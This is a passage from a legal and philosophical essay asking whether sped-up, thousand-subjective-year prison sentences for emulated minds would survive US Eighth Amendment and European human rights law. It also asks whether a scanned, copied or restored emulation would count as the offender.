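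Her view did not prevail in Boyd's case, but it gained some support the following year. In April 2026 Judge Emily Marks held the country's first full trial on nitrogen executions, in a case brought by Jeffery Lee, who had murdered two people in a pawnshop in 1998. *Appendix to Emergency Application* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains her rulings. She found that prisoners experience one to three minutes of severe air hunger, a desperate feeling of not getting enough breath that can be worse than pain because it brings a fear of dying. She still upheld the method on May 28 because she thought the suffering did not go well beyond what an execution requires.

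On June 8, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed Marks in *Lee v. Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections* (2026). The three judges accepted her facts but held that one to three minutes of such suffering was constitutionally "intolerable", observing that counting to 60 or 180 "is not a quick exercise". The next day, Marks found that a firing squad was a workable alternative and permanently barred Alabama from using nitrogen on Lee. Lee's expert had testified that four rifle bullets to the heart would make Lee unconscious within three to five seconds, before his brain could register any pain. Marks admitted that this was not intuitive, but Alabama had no usable evidence against it. Its expert claimed that the prisoner would feel severe pain for eight to ten seconds but could not name a study that supported this.

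On June 11 the Supreme Court voted 6-3 to leave the ban in place, again without giving reasons (Chandler, 2026, *Supreme Court nixes Alabama request for nitrogen execution*). Justices Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Gorsuch would have let the execution proceed. The ban covered only nitrogen, and Alabama executed Lee by lethal injection on September 17 (Equal Justice Initiative, 2026, *Alabama Executes Jeffery Lee Despite Jury Vote for Life*).

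The appeals court did not publish its decision as a precedent, so later panels don't have to follow it. A different appeals court allowed a nitrogen execution in Louisiana in 2025, after experts on both sides testified that the gas was painless. Marks is due to try eight more challenges to Alabama's method in June 2027.

Marks counted the time a prisoner spends experiencing the punishment, not the time the procedure takes, and this is the most useful part of these cases for an emulation. Nitrogen executions take around 20 minutes, but everyone argued about the few minutes in which the prisoner is awake. One of Lee's experts thought that suffering continues for three to five minutes after a person loses consciousness. Marks refused to consider this, reasoning that an unconscious person does not experience breathlessness in a way that matters constitutionally. The appeals court left the point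 open.

For a human prisoner, experienced minutes are also clock minutes, so no judge has had to choose between them. For an emulation running a million times faster than a brain, that choice would decide the case. Three minutes by the clock would be 5.7 subjective years of air hunger, and the three seconds a firing squad needs would be 35 days. If a court calls 180 seconds intolerable because of what the prisoner experiences, it would make little sense to ignore how much more an emulated prisoner experiences in the same time.

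### The thousand-year sentence in court

Suppose an emulation has tortured a child to death, and a state sentences it to 1,000 subjective years in a decent simulated prison, at a speed-up factor of a million. The state would have a strong case on the sentence's length, because it can already imprison people for life for possessing cocaine and execute murderers. Under Kennedy's narrow test, a judge would probably decide that no prison sentence is too long for this crime and end the analysis there.

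The prisoner would have to persuade the judge that serving 1,000 years is a different penalty from being sentenced to 1,000 years. A 30-year-old who gets life without parole might spend 50 years in prison, and the emulation would spend 20 times as long. If the judge accepted this and made the other comparisons in *Solem v. Helm*, the prisoner would have a much stronger case, because nobody in any state has ever served even 100 years. For a lesser crime, such as writing a bad check, the prisoner might not need those comparisons, because actually serving 1,000 years for it would fail any version of the test.

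A legislature that replaced its ordinary penalties for murder with compulsory sped-up terms would also risk leaving the state with no valid penalty for that crime. In *Weems v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that when even the minimum sentence is cruel and unusual, the fault lies in the law itself. Because no other law applied to Weems's crime, the Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case.

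The state's best defense of the method is the argument it would also make under the Convention, that a decent prison takes away only the prisoner's liberty. Any dread of the years ahead comes from the length of the sentence, not the speed of the computer. Running the prison at normal speed would not shorten a sentence of 1,000 subjective years, and it would keep the prisoner locked up for 1,000 calendar years.

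The state would also ask for deference. In *Harmelin v. Michigan*, Justice Kennedy said that setting prison terms is mainly a job for legislatures. The Alabama Attorney General's Office made a broader version of this argument when it asked the Supreme Court to let Lee's execution proceed. Its *Emergency Application for a Stay or Vacatur of the Injunction* (2026) objects that no court had ever permanently banned a method of execution enacted by a legislature, and that emotional distress is not severe pain. It adds that officials are not doing something barbaric unless scientists have reached a settled consensus against their method. A state could similarly argue that officials are not to blame for speeding up subjective time, because philosophers have not agreed that subjective time matters.

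This last argument undermines itself. If subjective time doesn't count, the state has sentenced a child's murderer to nine hours, and no legislature would pass a law to do that. The sentence makes sense as a severe punishment only if the state believes the prisoner really undergoes 1,000 years. A state that relied on that belief to pass the law can hardly claim in court to be uncertain about it.

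The prisoner's lawyers would begin with the word "unusual", since no government has ever punished anyone this way. Novelty alone has not been enough to block a punishment. In *In re Kemmler* (1890), the Supreme Court allowed New York to carry out the first execution by electric chair, and it has since let several nitrogen executions go ahead. But states introduced both methods as more humane than the ones they replaced. A state that speeds up prisoners' minds because it considers ordinary prison too mild would be using a new method to make punishment harsher.

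The lawyers would then argue that the punishment is designed to terrify, since the reason to choose 1,000 years over 50 is that the prospect is appalling. They would compare this to Sotomayor's view that conscious suffocation was built into nitrogen executions. The comparison is strongest if the simulation is empty or the prison refuses visits. It is weaker for a decent prison, because she was describing minutes of continuous panic, while most days of a long sentence are dull.

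The alternative would be an ordinary prison term at normal speed. Lee had to prove that Alabama could find rifles, sandbags and five good marksmen, whereas the emulated prisoner would only have to ask for a change to one computer setting. The state also could not use Missouri's argument in *Bucklew v. Precythe* that no state should have to be the first to try something new, because here the state would be the one experimenting.

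The method test is difficult to apply to an emulation because it is unclear which part of the sentence must stay the same. Bucklew, Boyd and Lee all proposed a different way to carry out their death sentences. An emulation that asks for 30 years at normal speed instead of 1,000 subjective years is asking for a shorter sentence, and a judge could fairly treat that as a complaint about length. The method test suits a narrower request, for the same number of subjective years at a speed that allows visits, medical care and appeals. At 1,000 times normal speed instead of a million, the sentence would take a calendar year, and the prisoner's lawyers could at least file an appeal before it ended. The state could easily make this change, and it is hard to think of a legitimate reason to refuse, but the prisoner would still serve all 1,000 subjective years.

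### Two ways of reading the Eighth Amendment

A judge's approach to the sentence would depend a good deal on the judge's theory of the Constitution. Judges who follow *Trop v. Dulles* apply present-day standards of decency. In *Graham v. Florida*, the majority looked for a national consensus in what state laws allowed and how often courts imposed the penalty, then asked whether the penalty served any legitimate purpose of punishment.

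These judges would learn little from looking for a consensus on a new technology. If only one state sped up its prisoners, the others might disapprove, or they might have no emulations to punish. The second step would hurt the state's case more, because public protection, rehabilitation and deterrence do little to justify such a sentence. The state would have to rely on retribution and explain why the same crime deserves 1,000 years for an emulation but about 50 for a human. The judges would probably strike the sentence down.

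Originalist judges ask what the words meant to people when the amendment was adopted. Scalia concluded in *Harmelin v. Michigan* that the Eighth Amendment bans cruel kinds of punishment, not long terms of an acceptable kind, and Thomas took the same view in *Ewing v. California*. The Court's majority moved in this direction in *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), a case on fines and jail for camping in public. Gorsuch's opinion described the clause as concerned with the method or kind of punishment. For a judge like Scalia, a complaint about the length of a prison sentence would fail at once, because imprisonment is an acceptable kind of punishment.

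The word "unusual" could still help the prisoner. In *Bucklew v. Precythe*, Gorsuch explained that burning people alive was unusual by 1791 because it had long fallen out of use. A new punishment cannot meet that description, but the legal scholar John Stinneford, whose work Gorsuch cited, argues that "unusual" originally meant contrary to long usage, so the amendment was aimed particularly at cruel innovations. He also thinks it covers punishments far harsher than tradition allowed for the same crime. On his reading, an originalist could reject 1,000 years of served imprisonment as both new and much too long.

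Even Thomas's test, the hardest for prisoners to meet, might prohibit subjective-time punishment. In *Baze v. Rees* (2008), a challenge to lethal injection in Kentucky, he wrote that a method of execution is unconstitutional only if it is "deliberately designed to inflict pain". Alabama could argue that it chose nitrogen to kill people and that any suffering was a side effect, but a legislature could not make that argument if it sped up prisoners' minds because 30 years in prison did not hurt enough.

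## Life sentences and the prospect of release in human rights law

American judges reviewing a long prison term mostly ask whether it was too harsh when imposed. The European Court of Human Rights rarely overturns a sentence for that reason, but it is much stricter about whether a life sentence will be reviewed later. Lawyers call a life sentence irreducible if it offers no real prospect of review and release. The court treats such a sentence as inhuman or degrading punishment, which Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans along with torture. If the "lawful sanctions" exception in the UN Convention against Torture covers only sanctions that are also lawful under international law, a state bound by the European Convention would find it hard to claim that an irreducible sentence qualifies.

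### Why a life sentence needs a review

In July 2013, the month before Roache's first post, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Vinter v. United Kingdom* on whole life orders, which she had overlooked. The case concerned three English murderers serving such orders. A government minister could release prisoners like them, but the published policy limited this to people who were dying or seriously incapacitated. Ministers had once reviewed whole life terms after 25 years, but a 2003 law ended those reviews.

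The British government argued that some crimes are so grave that they deserve lifelong imprisonment purely as punishment. It said a review would offer only a "tenuous hope", because the gravity of the crime never changes. The judges ruled against the government by 16 votes to one.

The judges did not object to life imprisonment as such. A state may keep a murderer in prison until death if the murderer remains dangerous, and it has wide discretion over the length of sentences. A sentence can violate Article 3 by being grossly disproportionate, but the judges expected this only on "rare and unique occasions".

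The court's main argument was that a state needs a legitimate reason to hold somebody, such as punishment, deterrence, public protection or rehabilitation, and that these reasons can change. A man who was dangerous at 25 may be harmless at 55, and only a review can show this. This answers the British government well, because a prisoner's dangerousness and progress can change even though the gravity of the crime is fixed.

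The judges also thought that a prisoner without a review can never atone, since nothing he does will affect his punishment. The punishment also grows with time: "the longer the prisoner lives, the longer his sentence". Finally, the judges appealed to human dignity. Germany's Constitutional Court had held that a state may not take away someone's freedom without giving them a chance of regaining it. In a separate opinion quoted in *Sentenced to die in prison* (Appleton and Gilman, 2022), Judge Power-Forde wrote that denying prisoners all hope would deny "a fundamental aspect of their humanity".

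The appeal to dignity is the weakest of these arguments. Judge Pisani, dissenting in a 2026 case, objected that nobody has clearly defined dignity and that the court argues circularly that perpetual imprisonment violates dignity because dignity prohibits perpetual imprisonment. His objection does not affect the argument about changing reasons.

The court found support in wider international law. Article 10(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes reform and social rehabilitation the essential aim of a prison system. The Human Rights Committee said in 1992 that no prison system should be only retributive. Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court must review a life sentence after 25 years and periodically after that, even for genocide. Its judges consider, among other things, whether the prisoner has genuinely turned away from the crime and could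 live in society again.

The European judges found clear support in these rules and in national practice for a first review within 25 years of the sentence, but they left the exact timing to each state. They also held that prisoners are entitled to know from the start what they must do to be considered for release, and when. A prisoner can therefore challenge an irreducible sentence on the day a court imposes it.

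### Retreat or clarification

Four years later, in *Hutchinson v. United Kingdom* (2017), the court accepted the same British system. Arthur Hutchinson was serving a whole life term for three murders. By then, the English Court of Appeal had ruled that the minister must release a whole-life prisoner whose detention is no longer justified. According to *Life imprisonment* (2024), the European court's factsheet, this ruling cleared up the conflict between the law and the published policy.

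This looks more like a retreat than a clarification, although formally the court kept the test from *Vinter* and changed only its view of English law. Appleton and Gilman point out that no prisoner under a whole life order had ever been released, and that the justice minister welcomed the judgment by saying it was right for the worst offenders to spend the rest of their lives in prison. The court has accepted other systems with little or no record of releases, but those systems were new, whereas the British minister had held the power to release these prisoners since 1997.

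The court also adopted a looser test for extradition in *Sanchez-Sanchez v. United Kingdom* (2022). People facing extradition must first show a real risk that they will get life without parole in the other country. The court then asks whether that country has some way to consider a prisoner's progress or other personal circumstances. It said that *Vinter* still applies in full to prisoners sentenced by European states. So a European state could have more freedom to extradite an emulation to a country that speeds up its prisoners than to run such a prison itself, unless the speed-up broke some other rule.

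### How long a prisoner can wait

Hungary has tested the 25-year figure most often. In 2014 the court held that the Hungarian president's power of pardon did not make life sentences reducible, because prisoners could not tell what they had to do to earn release. Hungary then introduced a compulsory pardon procedure that starts once a prisoner has served 40 years. The court found this wait too long in *T.P. and A.T. v. Hungary* (2016), although it had accepted a 40-year wait before its judgment in *Vinter*.

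| Case | Wait before the first review | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Törköly v. Hungary* (2011) | 40 years | Accepted |
| *Bodein v. France* (2014) | 30 years in prison, 26 of them after the sentence | Accepted |
| *T.P. and A.T. v. Hungary* (2016) | 40 years | Violation |
| *Éberling v. Hungary* (April 2026) | 40 years | Violation |
| *F.B. v. the Netherlands* (April 2026) | 28 years in prison, no more than 25 of them after the sentence on appeal | Accepted |
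| *Antonov v. Estonia* (April 2026) | 50 years after the life sentence | Violation |

The court repeated its view of the Hungarian system in 2025 and again in *Éberling and Others v. Hungary* (2026), a case brought by seven prisoners. Hungary argued that the 40 years were mainly the "retribution phase" of the sentence. Courthouse News reports that many European countries review life sentences after 20 to 30 years. Pisani, the only judge to write a dissent, objected that the court was turning a recommendation into a rule. He could not see why the court had found a 26-year wait unlawful in Hungary when the same wait was lawful in France.

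In *Antonov v. Estonia* (2026), the prisoner had been serving life since 1996. In 2021 an Estonian court sentenced him to one year and three months for injuring another inmate, which restarted the 25-year wait for his first review and delayed it until 2046. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that he had brought the delay on himself, but objected that the rule imposed a new 25-year wait regardless of how minor the new crime was or how long the prisoner had already served. Two judges dissented, arguing that Estonia was entitled to set its own rules for prisoners who commit new crimes.

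*F.B. and Others v. the Netherlands* (2026) upheld the Dutch system for reviewing life sentences. After 25 years in custody, an advisory board considers whether a prisoner should start preparing for release, and three years later a minister decides whether to grant a pardon. The minister must give reasons, and the prisoner can go to court. Only one prisoner had received a pardon under the system by late 2024, but the system had existed only since 2017.

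Two other lines of cases concern whether a prisoner has a real chance to earn release. In *Murray v. the Netherlands* (2016), the court found a violation because a prisoner who needed psychiatric treatment never received it, so no request for a pardon could have succeeded. In a 2019 case, the court objected to Italian rules that denied parole to mafia prisoners who would not cooperate with the authorities. The court considered an earlier version of those rules in September 2026, and its *Article 3* page describes that regime as irreducible.

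Winning such a case rarely gets a prisoner released. In *Shynkovska and Others v. Ukraine* (2026), the court upheld complaints about the years before Ukraine's reform of March 2023, but decided that the ruling itself was sufficient compensation. Such a ruling would be even less useful to a sped-up prisoner who won after serving 1,000 subjective years.

### States that keep whole-life terms

Whole-life terms are fairly common outside Europe. Appleton and Gilman cite a global study that found them in 65 of 216 countries and territories. Seeds (2023) notes that the European view is not universal, and the United States is the clearest exception. Even in Europe, Hungary's constitution expressly allows life without parole for intentional violent crimes. In England and Wales, the number of prisoners serving whole life orders rose from 23 in 2000 to 63 in 2021.

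The usual justification for lifelong imprisonment is retribution. In the case of Myra Hindley, one of the "Moors murderers", Britain's highest court held that a sufficiently terrible crime could in principle deserve it. Governments also cite deterrence and public protection. Appleton and Gilman link the growth in life sentences to punitive politics and changes in the law, and say it is not necessarily a direct result of changes in the severity of murders.

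*Can states throw away the key?*, an academic critique of the European and Canadian rulings, argues that irreducible sentences do not inherently violate human rights. It favors New Zealand's approach and criticizes what judges have said about rehabilitation, atonement and the place of victims. It does not make a positive case for irreducible sentences.

Part of this defense is convincing. If a prisoner could deserve to die in prison, their reform alone would not show that the punishment should stop. But public protection is no reason to refuse a review, because reviewers can decide to keep a dangerous prisoner in prison. The disagreement is about whether punishment alone can justify holding someone forever.

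### A sentence with an end date

A human with a 1,000-year sentence will die in prison, so European judges could treat it as a life sentence. An emulation running at a million times normal speed will experience the 1,000 years and be released the same day. The government could therefore argue that it offers more than the chance of release that *Vinter* requires, because the emulation's release is certain.

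The end date answers some of the court's concerns, because the prisoner has something to hope for and the punishment doesn't grow just because the prisoner goes on living. Prisoners serving life without parole in the United States have described it as a slow death row, a description that would not fit a term that ends in freedom.

But the sentence is reducible in form only, if at all. As with young offenders under *Graham v. Florida*, certain release at the end is no substitute for a chance to earn it sooner. An emulation that had fully reformed after 30 years would still have 970 to serve, and by then the state might have no reason left to hold it except punishment. The argument about atonement applies too. Hungarian prisoners also had a date to look forward to, a guaranteed review after 40 years, but the court thought that was too far away.

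Pisani's dissent would help the government here. He argued that hope can't depend only on the number of years, and that judges should not speculate about how long a prisoner will live. The court would also have to extend its rule on life sentences to a fixed term. It might prefer to call 1,000 years grossly disproportionate, which would be simpler but would leave open what to do about a fixed term of 100 years for a terrible murder, where a review seems just as necessary.

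If the rule does apply, the 25 years before the first review must be counted in subjective time. Reviews are meant to assess how a prisoner has changed, and an emulation changes as it lives through its sentence. If a government counted calendar years instead, it could run the whole sentence about 25,000 times before the first review was due.

### A review after 13 minutes

At a speed-up factor of a million, 25 subjective years pass in about 13 minutes. No parole board could meet in that time, and most lawyers could not even read the file. If the prison kept running while the board worked, the prisoner would wait far longer than the board took:

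| Step on the outside clock | Prisoner's wait at a factor of 1,000,000 | Prisoner's wait at a factor of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-hour hearing | 114 years | 42 days |
| Six-month review | 500,000 years | 500 years |
| Three-year delay | 3 million years | 3,000 years |

Two of the prisoners in *F.B. and Others v. the Netherlands* complained that psychological assessments connected with their sentences had come more than three years late, and the government blamed staff shortages for a delay in another prisoner's case. If the emulation's review were delayed this long, the 1,000 years would run out first and the review would never take place.

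A prisoner who wanted to challenge the whole sentence would have to do so before it began. *Vinter* allows this, but a national court would have to postpone the sentence while judges considered the case. Antonov waited about three and a half years for the European court's judgment.

The most obvious solution is to pause the emulation at 25 subjective years. It would experience nothing while the board worked, so the delay would not add to its punishment, but the pauses would harm its life outside. A 1,000-year term with a review every 25 years needs 39 reviews. If each took six months and the board always refused release, the sentence would take nearly 20 calendar years instead of nine hours. A prisoner's daughter who was four at the trial would be 23 at the end of the sentence. The pause would also have to be automatic, because if a technician were five minutes late, the emulation would experience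 another nine and a half years before the review.

A paused prisoner can't take part in the review either. The Dutch system passed partly because prisoners and their lawyers can appear in court and argue that the prisoner has reformed. The prison would therefore have to run the emulation at normal speed for at least the hearing. The board would also need evidence about the previous 25 years, but people outside would have had only 13 minutes to observe the prisoner, so somebody would have to keep records from inside the simulation.

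The reviewers could also run at the same speed as the prisoner. A board of emulated judges, with emulated lawyers and psychologists, could spend six subjective months on a review in 16 seconds, and all 39 reviews would take about ten minutes. The prisoner would wait no longer in subjective time than a human prisoner does, and its family would hardly notice the delay.

This would take the reviewers 19.5 subjective years of work, shared among however many the state employed. They would also depend on the prison's computers, so the government could control how fast they think and switch them off, which is an unusual amount of power over an independent tribunal. Moving the board to separate hardware would help, but any appeal to human judges would bring back the original problem.

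The law could instead limit how much faster than real time a prisoner's mind runs. This rule is the easiest to understand but the most burdensome to follow. If a review takes six months and the law allows it to last no more than one subjective year for the prisoner, the speed-up factor can't exceed two. A 1,000-year subjective sentence would then take 500 calendar years. Even a factor of 1,000 is far too fast for an ordinary parole process.

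It would probably work best to run the emulation quickly between reviews and at normal speed during them. If the board released the emulation at the first review, it would have served about 25 and a half subjective years, while a little over six months would have passed outside. A state that wanted to save money or keep families together would have little reason to object. The plan becomes slow and expensive only if the prisoner stays in prison for centuries.

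A decision to release an emulation would also have to take effect quickly. The court's *Prisoners' rights* page lists a September 2026 judgment about two British prisoners who were released late because no supervised accommodation was available. An emulation running at full speed would serve another 114 subjective years if it waited an hour for somewhere to live, so the prison would have to slow it down as soon as the board decided to release it.

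### Rehabilitation after the punishment

Roache imagined that centuries of treatment could follow the 1,000-year sentence, all within the same day. This order seems wrong under European law, because states must give life prisoners a chance to reform during their punishment, so that reform can affect when they are released. Treatment that starts after the 1,000 years cannot shorten the sentence. It would also come after any damage the sentence had done, and might have to repair that damage first.

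Once the prisoner had served the whole punishment, only the need to protect the public could justify the extra centuries. Roache's alternative ending, exile in a simulated world, might be pleasant, but permanent exile is not a return to society, so it would have to be the former prisoner's choice.

### Home the next day

Human prisoners who serve very long terms are released into a world that has changed. The sped-up prisoner would instead return to a world one day older, after living through a thousand years. A partner would remember a conversation from yesterday's breakfast that the prisoner had forgotten centuries ago. The prisoner might also have trouble with the language. English has changed so much in a thousand years that modern speakers can't read the original *Beowulf* without training, and the language of an isolated community of inmates could change as much.

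Some of these problems are easier to fix than those of ordinary release. The Dutch government told the European court that it would use language lessons, cultural programs, and extra video and telephone calls to family in Morocco to prepare a prisoner whom it expected to deport there. An emulation could take similar lessons about its home town, and they would not go out of date because almost nothing outside would change while it studied.

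The Council of Europe, the organization behind the European Convention, recommends releasing prisoners gradually and under supervision. The state could easily give this prisoner a full year at normal speed, with visits home and somebody to help, since that would add only 0.1% to a 1,000-year sentence. The year would also give other people time to adjust, which they would need more than the prisoner would. The Dutch review considers how a release would affect victims and their relatives, who have normally had decades to come to terms with the crime. After a sped-up sentence, a murder victim's relatives could meet the killer in the street the day after the trial.

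Nobody knows whether a person could manage this return. Many prisoners struggle after 20 or 30 years, and no one has tried after 1,000. If the attempt failed, the state would have released somebody who could not live among other people, and still having a house and job would be little help.

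## Whether the emulation serving the sentence is the offender

A thousand-year sentence punishes the offender only if the mind in the simulated prison is the person who committed the crime. Roache doubted that philosophers would ever settle whether it is, because a scan might only copy the offender or, if it destroys the brain, kill them. A government that had abolished the death penalty could then unintentionally execute the offender and imprison somebody else.

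The doubt is much smaller if the offender was already an emulation at the time of the crime. Speeding up a running program doesn't obviously replace anyone. Moving the program to the prison's computer might, but *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that a digital mind can survive such a move. If the prison copied the emulation or restored it from a backup, though, the question of who is serving the sentence would come up again.

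### Who survives the scan

Even a conscious emulation might not be the offender. Chalmers points out that a molecule-for-molecule twin of him would have the same kind of experiences and still be someone else. Most theories of personal identity therefore require some continuous link between an earlier person and a later one, but they disagree about what the link is.

On psychological theories, personal identity consists of memories and other mental states that cause later ones. John Locke held such a view. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, he imagines losing his little finger and his consciousness going with it. The finger would then be the same self that the whole man was the day before, and would have to accept his actions as its own. By this standard, an emulation with the offender's memories is the offender, so the state is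 punishing the right person.

Biological theories hold that a person survives only if their brain or body does. A scan that destroys the brain would therefore kill the offender, and the emulation would be a new person who remembers the crime but didn't commit it.

On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. If the scan destroys the offender's brain, the offender survives as the emulation, but if the brain remains alive, the offender is still the human. It seems odd that a court could then make an innocent emulation guilty by destroying the original brain.

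Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34% favored a psychological view and 17% a biological one. The survey also asked whether a person would survive a machine that takes them apart and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, and 38% said they would survive while 31% said they would die. It did not ask about uploading.

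Chalmers leans toward survival, partly because of the gradual-replacement argument he also uses for consciousness. If surgeons replaced 1% of a man's brain each month, it would be hard to name a month in which he died, so he would presumably survive all 100 replacements. If he would also survive a replacement that took minutes, it is hard to see why replacing everything at once should kill him. On the other hand, if a scan leaves the man unharmed, it is natural to think that he is the original and the emulation is a copy, and it is unclear why killing him would turn the copy into him. Chalmers isn't sure which argument is right and would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is fairly confident only about gradual uploading, so a state that wanted to punish the right person would do better to replace his brain gradually than to scan it destructively.

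Even if the emulation is a different individual, it might still be responsible for the crime. *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* (Gurba, 2023) reports that Eric Olson and David Shoemaker think being the same individual is irrelevant to moral responsibility. Someone could therefore believe that humans are organisms and that the offender died in the scan, but that the emulation is still guilty because it is psychologically continuous with the offender. Gurba disagrees, arguing that any account of identity has ethical implications. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) supports Olson and Shoemaker's view, arguing that people can be responsible for actions they did not perform.

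Remembering a crime isn't enough to make someone guilty of it. Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, imagines a ray that gives an innocent woman, Barbara, another woman's memories of committing a murder. Pummer thinks Barbara deserves no punishment, because her memories come from the ray and not from having killed anyone. An emulation's memories, however, come from the crime, by way of the offender's brain and the scanner. Psychological and biological theorists disagree about whether that connection is enough to make the emulation the offender.

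### The offender stays in the cell

Now suppose the scan does no damage. The offender sits in an ordinary cell while a copy, made after the crime, serves 1,000 subjective years. The prison releases them both about nine hours later.

On biological and closest-continuer theories, the human is the offender and has served nine hours, and the copy is a new person. The state has therefore imprisoned an innocent person for 1,000 subjective years, unless guilt can pass to someone who is not the offender.

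On psychological theories, the human and the copy are both continuous with the person who committed the crime, but they can't both be that person, since they are now two people. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that this doesn't matter much, because what is important in survival is psychological connection and continuity, which one person can have with two successors. Each successor can deserve punishment for what the original did. Parfit quotes David Wiggins's remark that "a malefactor could scarcely evade responsibility by contriving his own fission".

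Pummer imagines a repentant killer who is hit by a drunk driver. Surgeons put the two halves of the killer's brain into two cloned bodies. Pummer calls the resulting people, Lefty and Righty, continuers, meaning that each would have been the killer if the other half of the brain had not survived. Lefty can't avoid punishment by saying that somebody else did it, since only a technicality in the logic of identity stops him from being the killer.

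If a scanned copy is a continuer in this sense, it isn't innocent. But its 1,000 years don't seem to count toward the human's sentence. Pummer holds that a crime Lefty commits after the division can't affect what Righty deserves, and the same should be true of time Lefty spends in prison. So the human offender has still served only nine hours.

The arrangement might still frighten the offender before the scan. Pummer thinks that someone about to divide should care about what happens to each continuer as much as about their own future, so the offender would have good reason to dread the copy's sentence. After the scan, the human in the cell could stop worrying, but the copy would be unable to avoid the sentence.

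Pummer's story supports this conclusion better than the prison case does, because Lefty and Righty each have half of the original brain and an equal claim to be the original person, while the copy has none of the brain. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, tries to avoid this problem by distinguishing types from tokens, as we distinguish a novel from its printed copies. Uploading preserves the type of person but not the particular token. Walker also imagines a duplicate of Hitler on trial at Nuremberg and concludes that the court should punish it for Hitler's crimes. But a type is abstract and can't commit a crime. A particular person committed Hitler's crimes, and the duplicate's lawyer would argue that the duplicate is not that person.

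### A thousand copies for one year each

To finish a sentence quickly, a state could make 1,000 copies of the offender and have each serve one year. If the copies ran at a million times normal speed, they would all finish in about 32 seconds.

Bostrom and Shulman propose that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. If so, the state has produced 1,000 years of imprisonment, but no copy has experienced more than one year of it. None has lost touch with the outside world for decades or faced the thought of centuries still to come, so the punishment is much milder than the one the court ordered.

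On a biological theory of identity, the state has imprisoned 1,000 new people for a year each, and if the scan destroyed the offender's brain, the offender died before serving any of the sentence. On a closest-continuer theory, if all 1,000 copies are equally close to the offender, none of them is the offender, because none is the closest.

On psychological theories, every copy can deserve punishment, but it isn't clear how much. Parfit asks whether, if an offender with a 20-year sentence divides in two, each of the resulting people should serve 20 years or only 10. Dividing the sentence would suit the state, because each of 1,000 copies would serve one year of a 1,000-year sentence. Pummer rejects this answer because it would mean that one of the resulting people, Lefty, deserves less punishment merely because the other, Righty, was lucky enough to survive.

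The alternative is that each copy deserves the full term, so that together they deserve a million years. In Pummer's example, a killer divides in two and each resulting person divides again, until after ten rounds 1,024 people each deserve the full sentence for a single murder. Pummer thinks some people will find this impossible to believe and others could defensibly accept it. It is harder to accept when the state makes the copies, because the state could then increase the total punishment deserved by making more copies, up to the prison's capacity.

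There are two ways to defend the state's plan. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that an exact copy may be either a new person or another instance of the original. If it is another instance, one person has served 1,000 years in 1,000 places at once. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that closely related copies might share responsibilities as a group, just as people answer for what they did when they were younger. But their examples are intellectual property and reputation, which a group can share more easily than a prison term, since the loneliness of 999 other copies does not make any one copy less lonely in its cell.

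The state would also have to release 1,000 people who all remember the same home and family. Perhaps it could merge them into one person who remembered 1,000 separate years in prison. Pummer argues that if several nearly identical people each deserve a certain punishment and then fuse, the resulting person deserves that punishment once. Each copy has served one year of its 1,000-year sentence, so by this rule the merged prisoner still deserves another 999 years, despite remembering 1,000 years in prison.

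### Restoring the offender from a backup

After 1,000 years, a prisoner might be too damaged or changed to go home. The state could avoid this by saving a backup just before the sentence, deleting the prisoner at the end and starting the backup. The person who came home would be exactly the one who had left the day before, with no memory of prison.

Parfit discusses a real case that is similar in some ways, in which certain sleeping pills leave a person awake for an hour but erase all memory of the second half. During that half hour, Parfit writes, his relation to himself the next day is in some respects like his relation to another person. He would have to write himself a letter to pass on anything he had decided, and he once found such a letter under his razor that he did not remember writing. If he had been in pain during the half hour, forgetting it would not have made it painless, and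 likewise somebody has lived through the 1,000 years even if nobody remembers them later.

The pill takes away only half an hour. Parfit also imagines a dying man with a replica on Mars. If the replica split off ten minutes ago, Parfit thinks the man has almost everything that matters in ordinary survival. If it split off 40 years ago and has lived its own life since, Parfit thinks its existence is better than nothing for the man but not nearly as good as surviving. By the end of the sentence, the prisoner has lived 1,000 years since the backup was made. Deleting that prisoner would be close to an execution, even though the state would call it a release.

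On psychological theories, then, the offender has served the sentence and died, and a second continuer, just as guilty, is released without serving any of it. On biological theories, if the offender was originally human, both the one who suffered and the one released are innocent. If the backup dates from before the crime, the one released is innocent on any theory that bases guilt on what a person has done.

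Some people would say instead that the restored offender has served the sentence and forgotten it. This sounds more natural if the prison keeps the same program running and erases every change made since the first day. But restoring a saved copy could produce exactly the same program, so the choice of method seems unlikely to decide whether the offender has served the sentence.

If an offender restored from a backup counts as unpunished, the state could run the sentence again, restore the backup again, and repeat this indefinitely, each time telling a court that the defendant had never been in prison. To prevent this, a ban on punishing anyone twice for the same crime would have to count every sentence served by a copy from the same backup.

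Restoring the backup would also defeat most of the reasons for punishing. The person released would not have reformed or learned anything from the state's condemnation. This could satisfy only a retributivist who cares that suffering took place but not how it affected anyone.

### The prisoner in year 900

Even if nobody copies or restores the emulation, a long enough sentence might wear away the link between the prisoner and the crime. Parfit distinguishes connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering what one did or keeping the same intentions or character, from continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of such links. A prisoner in year 900 is continuous with the murderer, because each day connects to the one before, but may have no memory of the murder and none of the murderer's personality.

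Parfit claims that a convict who is less closely connected to the person who committed the crime deserves less punishment, and may deserve none if the connections are very weak. His example is a 90-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses to having injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at 20. Parfit compares the later self to a sane accomplice, whose guilt depends on how much he had to do with the crime. He sees this as one reason why many countries set time limits on prosecution, and he thinks his view is consistent with the fact that these limits may not cover very serious crimes.

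In another passage Parfit imagines people with everlasting bodies whose direct psychological connections last only for a limited period, such as 500 years. If that were true of an emulation, whoever served the second half of a 1,000-year sentence would have no direct psychological connection to the murderer. The 500 years is only an illustration, and someone with an ordinary human memory might lose those connections much sooner. Outside the emulation, less than eight hours would pass between the start of the sentence and its 900th year.

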